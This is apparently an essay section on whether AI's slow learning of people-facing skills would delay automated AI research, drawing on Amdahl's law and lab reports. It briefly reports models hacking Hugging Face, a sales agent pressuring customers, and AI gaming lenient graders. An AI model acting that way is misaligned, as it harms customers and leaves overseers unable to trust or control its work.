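One way to reduce d is to predict the late outcome from early signs, as a surrogate index does for exam scores. Spotify uses a method of this kind to recommend new podcasts. It wants to know how much people will listen to a show over the next 60 days, but after 60 days the show is no longer new. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned from older podcasts how early listening relates to the 60-day total. The system updates its prediction for a new show as each day's listening data comes in, and it tracks how uncertain the prediction is so that it doesn't stop recommending the show too soon.

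In an A/B test, this worked significantly better than a version that didn't use the gradually arriving data, and Spotify now uses the approach for hundreds of millions of people. An earlier paper, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), compared this approach with two simpler methods. Waiting for the full 60 days did badly, because the system had to choose without feedback until the first results arrived. Using only the first two days of listening did about as well as the new method for a month, then fell behind.

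A sales agent that learned to put more pressure on customers might get more early promises to buy but fewer completed sales. As with tutors and exams, the developer would still need an occasional full-length round to check whether early promises predict completed sales.

Simulation can reduce K, because an agent could practise on simulated customers between live rounds and bring only its most promising new policy back to real ones. Training the writing assistant on 100,000 simulated conversations took about three days. If practice of that length could replace nine out of every ten live rounds, learning to make a 60-day sale would take 10 rounds of 63 days (21 months) instead of 100 rounds of 60 days (16 years). This would work only while the simulator remained accurate.

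Better sample efficiency is harder to place in the formula. Needing fewer conversations in each round greatly helps a small firm, but a service with a billion users already has more than enough conversations. That service saves time only if the learner also needs fewer rounds, for instance because it works out why a sale failed and corrects several mistakes at once. Even a perfect learner would have to wait 60 days to see how its first sale turned out, unless old recordings already contained the answer.

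Forethought expects AI to match or exceed human sample efficiency by the end of a software intelligence explosion. It suggests several routes, including better training algorithms, learning within a task without retraining, and practice on synthetic data. It guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within another year. That is only enough time for six consecutive 60-day sales, or one round of managing a team for a year. If the guess is right, AI would have to learn the slower skills mostly from what people had already done, with very little trial and error of its own.

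## Does automated AI research depend on skills with people?

The bottleneck argument depends on its third premise, that automated AI improvement requires skill with people, because a skill that takes 16 years to learn won't delay AI research that doesn't use it. AI companies do employ people who persuade, negotiate and manage. Whether those people would slow an otherwise automated cycle depends on how much of the work has to wait for them.

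### How much can a few slow steps matter?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and code was arriving faster than people could review it. Anthropic explains this with Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't sped up.

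Suppose a share h of the serial work in developing a new model stays at human speed, and everything else becomes a times as fast. Work that used to take one year then takes h + (1 − h)/a years, so the speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/a)

| Share left at human speed (h) | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Time for a one-year project in the second case |
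|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 76 days |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 22 days |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 7 days |

If h is 20%, the speed-up can never exceed 5, however fast the AI becomes. A small share of human work matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. Cutting h from 5% to 1% raises the overall speed by a third when a is 10, but triples it when a is 100.

Work done in parallel doesn't count towards h if it finishes before the work alongside it. Suppose a laboratory spends 300 days on experiments while a negotiator spends 90 days buying chips for the next model. The negotiation causes no delay. If the experiments ran 100 times as fast, they would take three days, and the laboratory would wait another 87 days for its chips unless it started the negotiation earlier or managed with the chips it had. So h can grow as AI gets faster, because tasks that used to finish before the experiments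 can start to cause delays.

The slow steps in AI research don't necessarily involve people. If training runs and experiments took up half the serial time and couldn't be sped up, research could at most double in speed, even in a laboratory with no staff.

### Where a laboratory deals with people

No laboratory appears to have published a breakdown of its serial time, so the answers in this table are rough judgements.

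| Work | Must the next model wait for it? | Can people keep doing it? | Does it shrink as AI replaces staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Yes, for major decisions | Yes | Partly, because fewer people have to agree |
| Managing researchers | Only while the research depends on them | Yes | Yes |
| Learning what users want | Mostly not, if the model is for internal research | Yes | No |
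| Buying expert data | Yes, if the model can't learn a research skill without it | Yes | Only once AI is better than the experts |
| Hiring | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Securing chips and power | Not if the existing computers are enough | Yes | No |
| Answering regulators | Only if it needs their permission | Yes | No, and it may grow |

Managing people looks like the hardest of these skills for an AI to learn, because the results take so long to arrive, but it is also the skill that automation makes least necessary. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. These agents need instructions and supervision, but nobody has to settle quarrels between them or persuade them not to resign. Luna, the shop manager that excused 27 late arrivals, would not have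 had to deal with lateness if its staff had been AI agents.

Some of this work has already disappeared. Fortune (2026) reports that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now do much of the troubleshooting. One employee quoted by Anthropic had mixed feelings about the same change because asking a colleague for a small favour used to bring people together.

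The agents still have to coordinate with one another, but they can use conventions that would fail with a stranger, just as an agent in the left-right game always scores 1 when paired with its own copy. The main reason for them to communicate in ordinary language is that human supervisors need to follow what they say.

Setting priorities involves two skills. One is judging which experiment is likely to work. This isn't a human-facing skill, because whether the judgement is right depends on the experiment's result and not on how a person responds. The other, which is human-facing, is getting team leaders who all want the same computers to accept a decision. An automated laboratory would need much less of this second skill.

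People could keep making the main decisions without slowing the research much, at least at first. If experiments run around the clock for two weeks and an hour-long meeting follows, the meeting takes up 0.3% of the cycle. If the experiments became 100 times as fast, they would take under three and a half hours, and the same meeting would take up almost a quarter of the cycle. The laboratory could hold fewer meetings, but only by leaving more of the decisions to AI.

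Users matter less for a model built for AI research than for a chatbot, because the research model's users are the laboratory's own researchers. The laboratory needs paying customers to fund its computers, but it can serve those customers with one model while it develops the next. It can also hire people while research continues, and it hires fewer when agents do more of the work.

Anthropic lists chip production and power grid expansion among the things that might limit AI progress. A good negotiator might get a company a lower price or an earlier delivery, but power stations would still take a long time to build. A software intelligence explosion, by definition, happens without much new hardware, so lack of skill at buying chips wouldn't make one less likely, though a shortage of chips might.

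The effect of regulators depends on what they regulate. A company that needed permission only to release a model could still use it internally to build the next one, but if it needed permission to start training, the whole cycle would have to wait. Companies also sometimes pause voluntarily. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It paused because people wanted time to deal with a danger, not because an AI lacked skill, and an AI that talked them into hurrying would have made things worse.

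People can keep doing everything in the table, so AI research may need human time without needing AI that is skilled with people. Teaching an AI these skills would not save all of that time either. An AI negotiator could answer a chip supplier within a second, but the supplier might still want a week to consult its lawyers.

### What the laboratories report

Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys the solution by itself. "Leads" is AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person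 supervises. AI led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found nothing at AL5.

The 26% doesn't imply that h is 74%, because it is a share of all the work, whereas h counts only work that the next step has to wait for. AI also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, and the work it does lead still takes some of a supervisor's time.

The overall speed-up is more informative. In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But in a March poll of 130 researchers that Anthropic described, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. If researchers' own work really goes four times as fast and the laboratory's research less than twice as fast, the formula implies that more than a third of the serial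 work hasn't sped up at all.

The poll figure may be the weaker of the two. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller than its staff believed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. If the true gain were two and a half times, the share that hadn't sped up could be as low as a sixth. Either share could include waiting for computers and reviewing code as well as meetings and negotiations, so neither measures how much AI research depends on skills with people.

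OpenAI says its research organisation used 3.1 days of agents' work for each day of human work in mid-August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, and that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set OpenAI's priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

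The same division of labour appears in ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Claude may be getting better at the first kind of decision. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had followed an unhelpful lead, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

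In a longer test, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, which required none of the human-facing skills.

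### Does research skill need the real world?

Reed's case against a rapid rise to general superintelligence starts from the view that AI systems become good at whatever they get to practise. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI systems. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If AI acquires skills this way, a system that masters AI research might still be bad at most other things.

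An AI with uneven skills could still run the research cycle. Reed treats programming as an exception to his argument, because code is a record of the work itself. An AI can also practise much of AI research without waiting for anyone to react, by changing some code, running an experiment and finding out whether the change helped.

He then argues that companies lack the data for other kinds of practice. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks still lack a comparable source of data. In an interview with Transformer, he applied the point to AI research itself, where some knowledge exists only in researchers' heads and some depends on studies that nobody has done. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their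 work aloud, AI companies would need months of recordings before they could start. He also suspects that their first attempt would fail and that such setbacks could add several years.

A software intelligence explosion doesn't include making chips, so the TSMC example applies to a broader kind of automation. Software research is easier to record. An AI company can collect its own staff's code, messages and experiments, and unlike a law firm or a shop, it doesn't have to worry about giving its knowledge to an outside AI company.

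There is plenty of data on many human-facing skills, so Reed's point that even an efficient learner needs some data matters less for them. Firms have millions of recorded calls, and Claude raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, even though the experimenters hadn't trained it to raise money. There is far less data on managing a team for a year, but an automated laboratory would have little use for that skill.

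He also doubts that an isolated laboratory could tell whether it was improving. Automatic graders can mark SWE-bench, a programming test, but the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions the graders accept. An AI trained on marks like these might appear to improve while its work got no better. This is a good reason for a laboratory to have people check the research, which takes their time. But they can check a sample rather than all of it, and they would mostly be checking code, not the AI's skill with people.

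Dwarkesh Patel, who covers AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast, also thinks AI needs enormous amounts of data for each skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he estimates that a person hears or reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. Larger models learn more from the same data, but Patel calculates from published trends that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. To supply the data, companies hire at least several hundred experts for each skill to produce examples and explain their reasoning.

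The need for expert data could delay AI research if the right experts are scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments, told the publication Transformer that the number of top specialists in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses is limited. But the company needs these specialists for their knowledge, and an AI can learn from their written examples without talking to them. So even if Patel is right about how much expert data AI needs, AI might not need to practise on people.

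Patel's essay leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can automate the rest of AI research. Patel (2025) was more doubtful in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to give machines that ability. He also argued that AI companies didn't seem to expect it either, because they were paying to teach their models office skills that a good learner would soon pick up at work. This second argument is weaker, since companies might pay for those skills simply because customers will buy them now. *The data black hole* says that training models on common office tasks is enormously valuable.

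### Learning how to learn first

Tom Davidson of Forethought divides future AI progress into three phases. In the first, AI comes to match people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI gets much better at research but perhaps not at other work. AI learns thousands of particular jobs across the economy only in the third. If he is right about the order, AI could learn to sell or manage after the explosion, and a shortage of live practice at those skills wouldn't have slowed the explosion.

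The plan depends on a learning method carrying over to new kinds of task, even when a system trained with it does not. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train programs to master either game. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah but can learn string theory. Davidson therefore expects that a method found to learn digital tasks from few examples will also work on real-world tasks.

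These examples differ in how well they apply to dealing with people. AlphaZero could practise against itself at both games because their rules decide who wins. In the left-right game, practising against itself can't teach an agent which side people prefer. A learning method can transfer well and still need information that only people can provide. The transformer needed large collections of pictures to learn image recognition. The human example is the most encouraging, since the same brain learns physics and negotiation, but people practise on each other from birth.

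Davidson's argument requires the first two phases to happen without much help from the third, and he is least sure about the first. He thinks a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because models have plenty of code to learn from but far fewer demonstrations of good research judgement. If models remain poor at applying what they learn to new tasks, companies may need to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job. That would be slow, but the missing skills are mainly ones that researchers use at a computer.

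Staff could still set priorities and deal with suppliers when the second phase begins, as long as AI didn't have to wait for them too often. Davidson dates the start of this phase to the point when a company's AIs working alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers working without recent AI. He thinks the two together might make ten times as much, because each is good at different things.

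Davidson also expects two slowdowns during the explosion. First, models learned today's techniques from millions of human-written explanations and examples. None will exist for techniques AI has just invented, so AI would have to write its own textbooks. Second, companies improve their data partly by paying human experts, who can't show a system how to do something better than any human can. AI would have to find better examples by thinking for a long time. Davidson would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the explosion's length, but this is a guess, and an independent estimate might be very different. Neither slowdown comes from AI's lack of practice with people.

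### A fast laboratory in a slow economy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption limits the speed of innovation, and Narayanan's slides for the World Bank describe a feedback loop between the two. People use a technology and expose its faults, developers fix them, and more people can then use it. Self-driving cars are their main example. According to Transformer, the cars' development followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because each round of learning had to be safe and practical on real roads.

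A laboratory can adopt an AI that does AI research much faster than society can adopt self-driving cars, because the AI has to satisfy the laboratory that built it rather than passengers, other drivers and the authorities. Before Anthropic released its coding tool in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. The share passed 80% within about 15 months. Anthropic's staff still had to learn new ways of working, but they didn't have to wait for the rest of the economy.

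Slow adoption elsewhere could still reduce a laboratory's income. If businesses bought less AI than expected, the laboratory would have less to spend on computers, and its experiments would take longer. This lack of money would limit research over the years, but the laboratory could start work on each new model without waiting for customers to adopt the previous one.

Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why businesses have been slow to adopt AI. He thinks the models lack the skills that most jobs need, and that a really capable AI would be easier for a firm to take on than a new employee, since it could read all the company's files within minutes. Yet he also expects AI to improve mainly through experience at work, with many copies doing different jobs and pooling what they learn. He guesses that human-level learning of this sort may take another five to ten years. If improvement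 did depend on such experience, AI progress would depend on work in the wider economy, but not necessarily on skill with people, since a copy could also learn something useful from a month of doing a firm's accounts.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a much stronger case for a limit on AI's effects in the economy than for a limit on the research cycle. A company that could build better AI very quickly would still depend on others to use it. Anthropic accepts that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, bring forward an election, or turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Transformer reports that both sides mostly agree that delays like these would remain. Reed's original argument also concerns AI's effects in the economy, since it is about skills outside AI research.

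New models could arrive faster than firms can test them with customers. If h is 5% and everything else is 100 times as fast, a model that now takes a year to develop would take 22 days. A firm that began a 60-day sales trial with one model would receive two newer ones before the results came in. It would then have to decide whether its findings about the old model's customers were still true of the new one's.
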